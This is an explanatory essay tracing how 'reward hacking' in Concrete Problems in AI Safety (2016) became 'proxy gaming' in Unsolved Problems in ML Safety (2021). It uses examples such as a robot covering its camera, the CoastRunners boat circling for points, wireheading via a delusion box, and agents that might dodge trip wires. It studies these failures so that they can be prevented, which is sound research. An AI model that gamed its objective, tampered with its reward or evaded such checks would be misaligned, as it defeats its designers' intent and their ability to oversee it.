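# From reward hacking to proxy gaming: how machine-learning safety agendas restated the problem of exploited objectives, 2016–2021

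## Background: objectives, proxies and two research agendas

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess can collect them by covering its camera. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed reward hacking among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) described a broader failure, which they called proxy gaming. In their account, both people and programs can exploit any measurable stand-in for a goal, such as a game score, a count of clicks or a student's grade average.

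### How a reward function shapes behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, which researchers call an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated building or a real one. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen, say) and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and a reward function returns a number for what the agent has just done. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and at first that rule is usually close to random. The training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts it so that the actions that led to high totals become more likely. In symbols, it searches for the policy π that maximizes

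E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π ],

the expected sum of the rewards r from the first step to the last, T. (Many designers count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which makes no difference to the argument.) The designer's intention has no term of its own in this expression. It influences the outcome only so far as the reward function captures it.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The same example helps distinguish the true objective, the proxy and the optimizer, which are easily confused. The true objective is what the people in the office want: a clean room, with the furniture intact and no one's phone thrown away. The robot can't measure this directly, so the designer writes a reward function that gives a higher reward the fewer messes the robot's camera detects. The number of detected messes is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for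 the true objective. The optimizer is whatever searches for ways to increase the reward. Here it is the training algorithm together with the agent it produces, but in other settings it can be a company or a person.

An example with invented numbers shows how a proxy can stop matching the true objective. Suppose the office has ten messes, a training run lasts ten minutes, and at the end of each minute the robot loses one point for every mess in view. A robot that stands still with its camera on finishes with −100. A robot that clears one mess a minute loses nine points, then eight, and so on down to none, for a total of −45. A robot that covers its lens in the first minute finishes with 0, and the office is as dirty as before. As long as the search finds only robots that stand idle or clean at different rates, the proxy ranks them as the designer would. Once the search finds a robot that covers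 its lens, the proxy ranks it above the one that cleans. This requires no malfunction and no wish to cheat, because the algorithm selects only for high totals.

The designer can add a penalty for a covered lens, and in a case this simple the repair might hold. But the new reward function is still a proxy, for reasons beyond carelessness, one of which is the agent's limited perception. In most reinforcement-learning research the agent receives its reward directly, like the score in a game, whereas in a real task it must bring about some state of the world that it can check only through imperfect sensors. Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, some reward function over the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. Often, though, its long-term dependencies are too complicated for anyone to use it in practice.

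Designers also use proxies because the true objective can take too long to measure. A designer may want to maximize something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. Training takes far too many runs for anyone to inspect each one for hours, so the designer settles for something easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy on entering the room or, easier still, whether there is visible dirt on the floor. People also leave much of what they want unstated until something breaks. A designer who rewards a robot for moving a box across a room has probably not thought about the vase in its path. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about larger goals, noting that wellbeing is hard even to define, while clicks and watch time are easy to count.

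Board games come closest to an exception. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a reward for winning is very nearly the true objective. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a physical device still has to keep the score, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had a name for this pattern long before 2016. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so it may try to control something that has moved with inflation in the past, such as a measure of the money supply. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, doubted that the old relationship would hold under such control, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published after a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of that paper, looks back on Britain's change of monetary policy in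 1971 and calls the experience that followed troublesome. Goodhart's law, in the original wording, holds that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000) repeats an explanation from a reference book, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. When the authorities try to control one kind of money, business can move to another.

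The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre credits Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability, with the formulation that Strathern was following. Unlike Goodhart's original, this version doesn't mention statistics or economic policy, which is why it is so easily applied in other fields. Both AI safety agendas quote a version of it under Goodhart's name.

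Amodei and colleagues also give an example involving the cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, the robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, so a designer might measure its work by how much bleach it uses. But if the designer rewards the robot based on that amount, it can get a high reward by pouring the bottle down the drain.

In Goodhart's own example, the optimizers were banks and their customers. Machine learning has since added a setting where people optimize against a program. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and then publishes it, much as a lender might score applicants for credit. The people being scored can alter their own data with some effort or expense, and they have most reason to alter the items that carry the most weight. If the statistician keeps using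 the old formula, its predictions will be too high. Here people game a trained model that serves as the proxy, whereas in the robot's case a machine exploits a proxy that a person wrote.

### Two agendas for a young field

A research agenda is a paper that mainly chooses problems to work on. It explains why they matter, reviews what others have tried and suggests first experiments, and it may report no new results. Established disciplines do most of this through textbooks and conferences, but AI safety had few of either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for agents, described a field without a general consensus on its research problems, and counted the 2016 paper among several recent efforts to turn broad concerns into technical questions. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, analysed the publication record and found that research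 had grown significantly since 2015, with most of the technical issues still open. As late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), the field had workshops and panels at the large machine-learning meetings but no independent conference. In such a field, a heading on a widely read list of problems can strongly affect which failures people recognize as examples of one problem and which older literature they consult for methods.

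The first of the two agendas, a paper by six researchers, appeared in June 2016. OpenAI's notice of 21 June, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), credits researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, with leading the work. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. In Google's announcement the next day, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and said that the group wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. The paper therefore deals with accidents, meaning harmful and unexpected results from a system built for a particular task, and sets aside scenarios about superintelligent machines.

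Reward hacking is one of five kinds of accident on the list, and the cleaning robot also illustrates the other four. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (negative side effects). It might have to decide whether a stray object is rubbish when it can only occasionally ask (scalable oversight). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or use habits learned in the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

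The list was still being discussed in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* described it as a commonly cited taxonomy but argued that it misses important features of real deployments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credited the 2016 paper with building a technical programme from the concerns of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had treated advanced AI as a threat to human existence.

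The second agenda came out on 28 September 2021 and was revised several times up to June 2022. Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt, both at Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google and Schulman of OpenAI. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the first agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues present their paper as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, informed by five years of hindsight. They sort the problems under four headings. Robustness is the ability to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring is the detection of misuse and of unexpected behaviour in a model. Alignment, which includes proxy gaming, concerns building models that safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety covers the setting in which people run these systems, including its computer security.

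Both groups were writing for machine-learning researchers, many of whom had no interest in safety. Hendrycks has been open about wanting to recruit them, writing in a comment on the paper that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that more than a third of the machine-learning community ought to be working on safety. Hendrycks and a co-author later added that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. An author who wants to draw in specialists on, say, attacks against image classifiers has a reason to describe reward hacking in their terms, so the change of vocabulary need not mean that the failure itself had changed.

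### Machine learning in 2016 and in 2021

Amodei and colleagues listed computer vision, video games, autonomous vehicles and Go among their field's recent successes. They expected safety problems to grow because reinforcement learning looked increasingly promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. Researchers could also observe these problems in games. By January 2017 Amodei had moved to OpenAI. *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented the same five problems alongside video clips of agents in Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and other software for training them. One slide was titled "Reward Hacking in the Wild".

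The 2016 paper argues that a system that only outputs recommendations to a human user, such as a speech system, typically has limited potential to do harm. It was more concerned about machines that act directly on the world, such as those that control industrial processes. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues treated online platforms as a leading case of harm. They wrote that some platforms had maximized clickthrough as an approximation to enjoyment, which unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. In this case the harm came through users' own clicks rather than through a machine acting directly on the world.

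The 2021 agenda opens with machine learning in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres. It also responds to large pretrained models. Developers first train these models on huge amounts of text or images, commonly by having them predict missing or upcoming pieces, and then adapt them to particular uses. Some of the models' abilities are not chosen in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. They also describe an image-and-text model whose users found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. The game agents of 2016 had a score that their designers could print on the screen, but developers have to construct one for a model that answers questions in ordinary language.

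Between 2016 and 2021, the problem may have changed only in its name and framing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) already cites Goodhart's law, discusses an advertising system that takes clicks as a sign of usefulness and ends up amplifying whatever was briefly popular, and predicts that reward hacking will become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. On this reading, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) gave a broader label to a problem that had already been largely recognized. But its definition also covers optimizers that the earlier paper left at the margin, including students who pick easy courses to protect their grades and adversaries who try to make a system fail. A defence that works against one kind of optimizer has some chance of working against the others if these are all one phenomenon. If they only resemble each other, methods for stopping a robot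 from covering its camera may be of little use to a platform whose users click on things they later regret.

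## The 2016 problem: what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" meant by reward hacking

As Amodei and colleagues define it, reward hacking happens when a designer's objective function allows a shortcut that earns a top score but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The robot that covers its lens earns the highest total available under its reward function, so a better search or a longer training run makes that behavior more likely.

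"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where in the development process things go wrong. Reward hacking and negative side effects both come from a wrong objective function, which leads to harm even if the system learns perfectly from unlimited data. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or could ask a person to judge each case, but checking the system's behavior that way is impractical to do often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system fails because of poor training data or a model too simple for its task.

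A robot that causes a side effect usually still completes its task. If it knocks over a vase while moving a box across the room, it still delivers the box, and the vase breaks because the reward function gave the vase no value. A robot that hacks its reward may not do the task at all. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might disable its own vision, cover the dirt with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes. If the designer instead rewarded it for each mess it cleaned up, disabling its vision would gain it nothing, but it could get more reward by making messes and then cleaning them.

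### A circuit that became a radio

Amodei and colleagues cite a case from electronics to show that such things happen. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by generating many candidate designs, scoring each one and combining the best into a new generation. One such algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio instead. Bird and Layzell give the full account in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

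Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Conventional oscillators take their timing from a capacitor, and the aim was to do without one. The program wired up ten transistors through a board of switches, measured the output of the physical circuit and computed its fitness, which plays the part of a reward:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

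Here f is the average frequency over 20 samples taken at intervals of 100 microseconds, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them, and k is a constant. The frequency term is largest when the output is steady and on target. It did not apply below 60 Hz, so that mains hum could not be counted as oscillation. The amplitude a, the strength of the output, earned points even when the output was only noise. Layzell included it deliberately because evolution had never got started in preliminary trials where only true oscillation counted, since a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates.

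Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed regular for the two milliseconds of sampling. Bird and Layzell present this as a success, because their paper is about how new sense organs evolve and the circuit had evolved its own sensor. Anyone who needed a clock would have called it a failure. The circuit behaves the same way in either case, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends only on what the designer intended.

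### Six sources

Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which reward hacking can arise. The first is partially observed goals, as when the robot can judge the office only by what its camera shows. In theory, a reward function could still capture the true goal by using a belief state, which gives a probability for every condition the office might be in, based on everything the robot has seen and done. A robot that covered its lens would gain nothing under such a reward, because its earlier observations would still make a dirty office likely. But the reward at each moment would then depend on the robot's whole history.

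A second source of reward hacking is complexity. Just as longer programs have more bugs, a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have a workable hack open to it. The paper gives the example of Super Mario World, a video game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. (People, rather than a learning agent, worked this out using software tools.) Another example is a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write past its allotted memory and change adjacent data. If the reward is stored there, the agent may come across actions that set it to an enormous value. The training algorithm cannot distinguish this from any other way of scoring well.

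Abstract rewards are a source of reward hacking because some goals involve concepts that nobody can define in code. A designer would have to train a neural network to recognize them, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A learned reward function may take thousands of numbers as its input, such as every pixel in an image. An agent can exploit the function if its values are absurdly high in even one direction.

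"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law as a separate source of reward hacking and illustrates it with a robot that pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues regard their fifth source, feedback loops, as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure breaks down because it reinforces itself. Their example is an algorithm that shows popular advertisements in larger type and judges popularity by clicks.

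In a hypothetical example of this loop, two equally useful ads each draw clicks from 2 per cent of readers in ordinary type and 3 per cent in large type. On the first morning, ad A happens to get a few more clicks than ad B, so the algorithm sets A in large type and its click rate rises to 3 per cent. From then on, A looks like the better ad in each day's data. Clicks, which the designer meant as a measure of usefulness, now mainly reflect type size.

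Engineers already knew about loops of this kind. Sculley and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, imagine a module that chooses the font size of news headlines. Once it starts using click rates as an input, it might gradually enlarge every headline without end. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in a later version of the paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, that two systems can form a loop with no direct connection between them. One might choose the products on a web page while the other chooses the reviews, and each changes what users click in the other's part of the page. Such loops are harder to detect when they work slowly.

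For its advertising example, the agenda cites *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which studied the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The basic version of such a system ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. The choice of ads then affects what users click, what advertisers bid next and what data the next model learns from. Bottou and colleagues also describe how advertisers can exploit the ranking. They can raise an irrelevant ad's rank by temporarily bidding more, or write a deceptive ad that draws many clicks and leads to a spam site. The 2016 agenda includes the self-reinforcing loop but leaves out this exploitation by advertisers.

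The sixth source, environmental embedding, applies even to board games, where an agent might tamper with the device that keeps the score. Researchers call this wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat could push a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalization of wireheading, which they treat as one case among six and consider particularly difficult to prevent. They worry about it most when a person supplies the reward, because the agent could then gain by coercing or harming that person.

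### General causes or designers' mistakes

Amodei and colleagues argue that similar failures in such different fields suggest general causes that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. Research on those causes could therefore, in their view, be worth more than fixing each case separately. This is their answer to the possible objection that the failures are separate mistakes and that each designer should simply choose a better objective.

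The radio supports the first half of that argument. Layzell knew that the fitness function would reward noise, but without that reward the search had nothing to guide it. The ad business supports it too. Operators corrected for bad ads by adding terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the ranking score, but those terms are also estimates from statistical models. When Bottou and colleagues tuned part of Bing's auction, they maximized the estimated value of the ads to advertisers instead of the publisher's revenue, because higher prices can raise revenue without improving the ads. They describe the new criterion as a heuristic proxy for future revenue. In both cases competent people understood the problem, and the best they could do was choose a less flawed proxy.

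Much of the other evidence in the 2016 paper is weaker. The board-game player and the robots that close their eyes or waste bleach are hypothetical. Agents had already exploited glitches in video games (the best-known case, a boat-racing agent, followed later that year), but a list of such incidents doesn't show how many of them designers could have prevented with more care. Amodei and colleagues also concede that in the simple systems of their day the problem may not occur, or that designers can correct it as they go. For example, testing would catch an ad system with an obviously broken feedback loop, or the company would lose some revenue before replacing it. They forecast worse problems from complicated reward functions and from agents that act over long periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it.

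The second half of the argument also requires that the same solution work for different cases. Amodei and colleagues give a direct reason to expect this for side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, so a robot that learns to avoid it while painting could also avoid it while cleaning. They give no comparable reason for reward hacking. A longer sampling time might have exposed the radio, but it would do nothing about an ad in large type. The six sources look more like a list of recurring difficulties than one mechanism, and they overlap. For example, a robot that covers its lens has an imperfect view of its goal and has also interfered with the device that measures its reward.

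"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already applied the term "reward hacking" well beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition covers any objective function, and its examples include a genetic algorithm, a click-prediction system and neural networks that misclassify their inputs. The proposed remedies are narrower, since nearly all of them assume an agent that acts and a reward function that scores its actions.

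### Ten remedies

Amodei and colleagues call their ten remedies preliminary and warn that a full solution looks very difficult. They explicitly match only some of the remedies to a source of reward hacking, though how a remedy works usually makes clear which source it would help with.

An ordinary reward function stays fixed while the agent searches for its weak points. An adversarial reward function would itself be an agent that looks for situations the system under training rates highly but a person would rate low. This could help with any flaw the designer hasn't foreseen, whether it comes from limited perception, a learned concept or a correlation that fails. But the checking agent must be more powerful than the one it checks, in a sense that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls subtle and doesn't define.

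A designer could also combine multiple rewards, which makes most sense when reward hacking comes from partially observed goals or Goodhart's law. Suppose the cleaning robot's score is the lowest of three readings, from a camera, a dust sensor and a visitor's opinion. Covering the camera would then not raise its score. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that some behaviour could still fool all the measures at once. Sweeping dirt under a rug might do so.

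"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests counterexample resistance as a remedy specific to abstract rewards, drawing on research on image classifiers. One method is adversarial training, in which the developer adds deceptive inputs, called adversarial examples, to the training data with their correct labels. Networks that estimate their own uncertainty may also help. Amodei and colleagues expect counterexample resistance to solve only part of the problem, since adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking.

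"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes careful engineering as the answer to bugs such as the buffer overflow, and so to the reward hacking that arises in complicated systems. Developers can test the code, prove mathematically that parts of it meet their specification, or use a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal. These methods won't catch every bug, so the paper suggests that a small, highly reliable core agent might keep the rest of the system in order.

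"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests reward pretraining for feedback loops and environmental embedding, where the agent can influence its own reward. The designer trains the reward function in advance, from examples of situations with their rewards or from records of behaviour, and then freezes it. The agent cannot affect what the function learns, but nobody can improve it afterwards either, which may create other weaknesses.

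Three further remedies are aimed mainly at wireheading. In model lookahead, the agent plans with a model of its environment, and the designer bases rewards on the states it predicts. The designer can then penalize a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it out. A penalty afterwards would come too late, because the new function would already determine the rewards. Amodei and colleagues compare the agent to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug but doesn't want to be an addict. They name no weakness, but the method can't be used for an agent that doesn't plan.

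Variable indifference would have the agent optimize some variables and leave others alone, such as the content of the reward function or people's behaviour. The difficulty is picking out the variables that people care about in the world, rather than partial observations of them.

In adversarial blinding, the designer trains the agent so that it can't represent some part of its environment, such as how its reward is produced. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't name a specific limit of this approach either, but its radio example suggests one, because evolution found the loophole by trial and error even though the circuits had no understanding of how the program scored them.

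Reward capping sets a maximum reward, which removes the incentive to seek a rare, enormous payoff, such as one from a buffer overflow. It can't stop the robot from covering its lens. In the ten-minute example, that robot loses no points, and neither would a robot in a spotless office, so both would get the same reward under any cap. A cap on each step may also be too weak, because an agent could collect the maximum repeatedly. The designer might have to limit the total reward.

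The last proposal, trip wires, is meant to detect hacking from any source. The designer leaves a plausible vulnerability in the system that an agent with the right goals would not exploit, and stops the agent at once if it takes advantage of the flaw. A capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and cause harm elsewhere that is harder to notice.

### The delusion box

Amodei and colleagues complain that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and ask for experiments that produce the problem and test solutions. This was a fair description of research on wireheading, though not of the radio or the ad systems. Their own proposal starts from Ring and Orseau's 2011 thought experiment in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

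The delusion box stands between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program, d, for the box. The box applies d to the world's observation, o′, so the agent receives o = d(o′). At first, d leaves the observation unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, forever.

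Ring and Orseau work out how sure of the box's existence the agent must be before it does this. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore turn to the box at the latest when

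P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that gets an average reward of 0.5 from its real task needs to be two-thirds sure before it prefers delusion, and one that gets 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure. By this calculation, an agent that does worse at its real task needs less certainty.

An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations can also use the box to show itself the goal, and one that tries to predict its observations can use it to make them predictable. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it produces itself. All four are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs only where they could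 give them.

Amodei and colleagues wanted to see what practical learning algorithms would do. An experimenter can attach a delusion box to any reinforcement-learning environment, but they saw more value in environments where one arises naturally. For example, in a rich enough physics simulation, an agent might alter the light waves around it and so distort what it sees. The experimenter could then look for training methods whose agents achieve goals in the outside world across many such environments without being fooled by the delusions. In their discussion of scalable oversight, they suggest a simpler test, an Atari game in which the agent can change the score on the screen without changing the real one.

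### The other agenda of 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced its own list of problems on 27 July 2016, a month after the list from Google and OpenAI (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) acknowledge a fair amount of overlap between the two lists and credit conversations with Christiano for some of their eight topics. They see the main difference as their preference for broader and less explored questions.

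They also use the term reward hacking more narrowly, for a system that takes control of the physical mechanism that dispenses its reward. In their view the whole problem can be traced to a single failure, which is that designers define goals by what a system senses and not by the state of the world. Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A person places a real sandwich there once, which gives the system a goal state G to compare with any other state S:

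U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The function φ condenses a full description of the world into a few numbers, and the score U falls as those numbers move away from the ones for G. The system might cheat by putting a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Its sensors would give the same readings as for a real sandwich, but the readings would differ if the system moved the camera. A φ that helps to predict future observations should therefore give different numbers for the two states.

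A delusion box defeats this scheme because it can also fake the future observations. Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at how the system entered the delusion. Just before that, it could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so the value of φ would have been far from its value at G. If the designer allows φ to change only slowly, it can't jump to G's value a moment later. They offer this as a research direction, not a finished method.

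Taylor and colleagues also set a stricter test, that solutions must still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. They consider it unsatisfactory in the long run to rely on a system not knowing something it could discover. Adversarial blinding and trip wires both rely on this. They are equally doubtful about ever more elaborate sensors, and that doubt counts against at least some versions of multiple rewards.

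Reward hacking, as Amodei and colleagues discuss it, therefore appears under several of MIRI's headings. One covers strange edge cases, such as a system that learns the concept of a screwdriver from examples and then makes extremely tiny ones because they are cheap. Another is mild optimization, which aims for systems that reach a goal well enough and then stop. A learner that finds a glitch in a video game will exploit it and ignore the rest of the game, so a more capable learner can be less likely to win in the sense that people care about. To study this, Taylor and colleagues propose a series of environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that a particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers would look for methods that get a high score without using the glitches.

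## Exploits of hand-written objectives and the lists that collected them

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for experiments on reward hacking, OpenAI published an example that its researchers had produced unintentionally. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei dated 21 December 2016, describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. The game's boat has since become the standard illustration of reward hacking, and the 2021 agenda uses it too.

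### The boat race

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning algorithms on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circuits to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players and, according to OpenAI, higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

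The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote this proxy. It had presumably worked well enough for human players, who want to win a boat race however points are awarded, whereas the agent was trained only on the points. Clark and Amodei first suggest using this difference by training the agent to imitate people. It would then finish the course, because nearly all people do. They also suggest having people rate the agent's play, and training it on many similar games so that it learns a "common sense" reward function in which finishing matters. They warn that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat the penalty as small in every game.

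### When a bonus outweighs the goal

Designers have a good reason to reward hitting targets along the way. As Layzell found with the oscillator, a search that never reaches a reward has nothing to guide it. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for steps towards the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by nine researchers at the AI company DeepMind, attributes the boat's behaviour to poorly designed shaping.

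An example with invented numbers shows how shaping goes wrong. Suppose a boat gets 100 points for crossing the finish line, which ends a run that otherwise lasts 1,000 steps. Three targets in a lagoon give 10 points each and reappear every 20 steps. A boat that circles there earns 30 points per circuit. After four circuits it has 120 points, more than it would get for finishing, and after 1,000 steps it has 1,500.

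Making the bonus smaller does not reliably fix the problem. At one point per target, the circling boat still earns 150 points. At half a point it earns 75, less than racing would earn, but a run of 2,000 steps would bring it back up to 150.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had published a better answer in 1999. The designer gives every state s of the game a number φ(s), called its potential, which might be the distance covered along the course. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

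F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential, so the agent loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up. Say the potential is 40 at the entrance to the lagoon and 50, 60 and 70 at the three targets. One circuit then pays 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 = 0, and so do fifty. Crossing the line still pays 100.

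The same cancellation happens on any route. Each potential in the middle of a run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designer gives every possible end point the same potential, all runs from the same start collect the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which run is best. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular game, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

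Engineers had seen this failure well before the boat. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list discussed below, includes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned reward for getting closer to a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. The formula would have added the missing penalty. The list also includes a soccer robot, described in the 1999 paper, whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, so it got to the ball and vibrated against it as fast as it could.

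Potential-based shaping, a mathematical remedy for this kind of loop, was 17 years old when the boat began looping in the lagoon. But it protects only the reward to which the designer adds the bonus. By OpenAI's account, CoastRunners had no reward for finishing, so the targets were the whole objective rather than a supplement to a correct one. Potential-based shaping can make the right final reward easier to learn, but it can't correct a wrong one.

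### A flipped block and a sliding walker

A designer who avoids a badly chosen bonus can still describe the finished task incompletely. In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the block is stacked, and roughly the same height when the block lies upside down on the table. The agent flipped the red block over, which was much easier than stacking it.

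Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to leave out until the flipped block makes them obvious. The researchers suggest that people could judge outcomes instead of specifying them, since judging is often easier, although a robot hand trained this way had already fooled its human evaluators.

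Their other example, from a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes this to a quirk in the physics software, which produced phantom forces when one leg overlapped the other. Rewarding a robot for speed makes some sense if it can only move by walking. The designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated world worked like the real one.

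Krakovna and colleagues can treat the walker and the Lego block as one problem because they use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition also applies to people, and one of their first examples is a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. A year and a half before "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", researchers at another laboratory were already describing human and machine exploits in the same terms.

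Krakovna and colleagues also accept that, as with the evolved radio, whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on the purpose. If researchers use an Atari game to test how good a learning algorithm is, an agent that wins through a loophole has passed. They put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move startled experts and helped win the game. Nobody expected either solution, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell unwanted exploits from welcome surprises. Like Taylor and colleagues in 2016, they expect loopholes to do more damage as algorithms get better at finding them.

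### From anecdotes to a spreadsheet

People who work with evolutionary algorithms had been telling each other stories of exploited objectives for decades, mostly in person. A bug that ruins an experiment seldom gets into the published paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) printed 32 of these stories, selected from 90 submissions that the organizers received after asking for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They made the contributors co-authors, so most of the stories are first-hand.

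Not all 32 cases are failures. Some evolved solutions went beyond what the experimenters had thought possible, and some resembled solutions found in nature. The rest fall under two headings that match the Lego block and the walker fairly well, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", in which evolution found and exploited bugs that nobody knew about.

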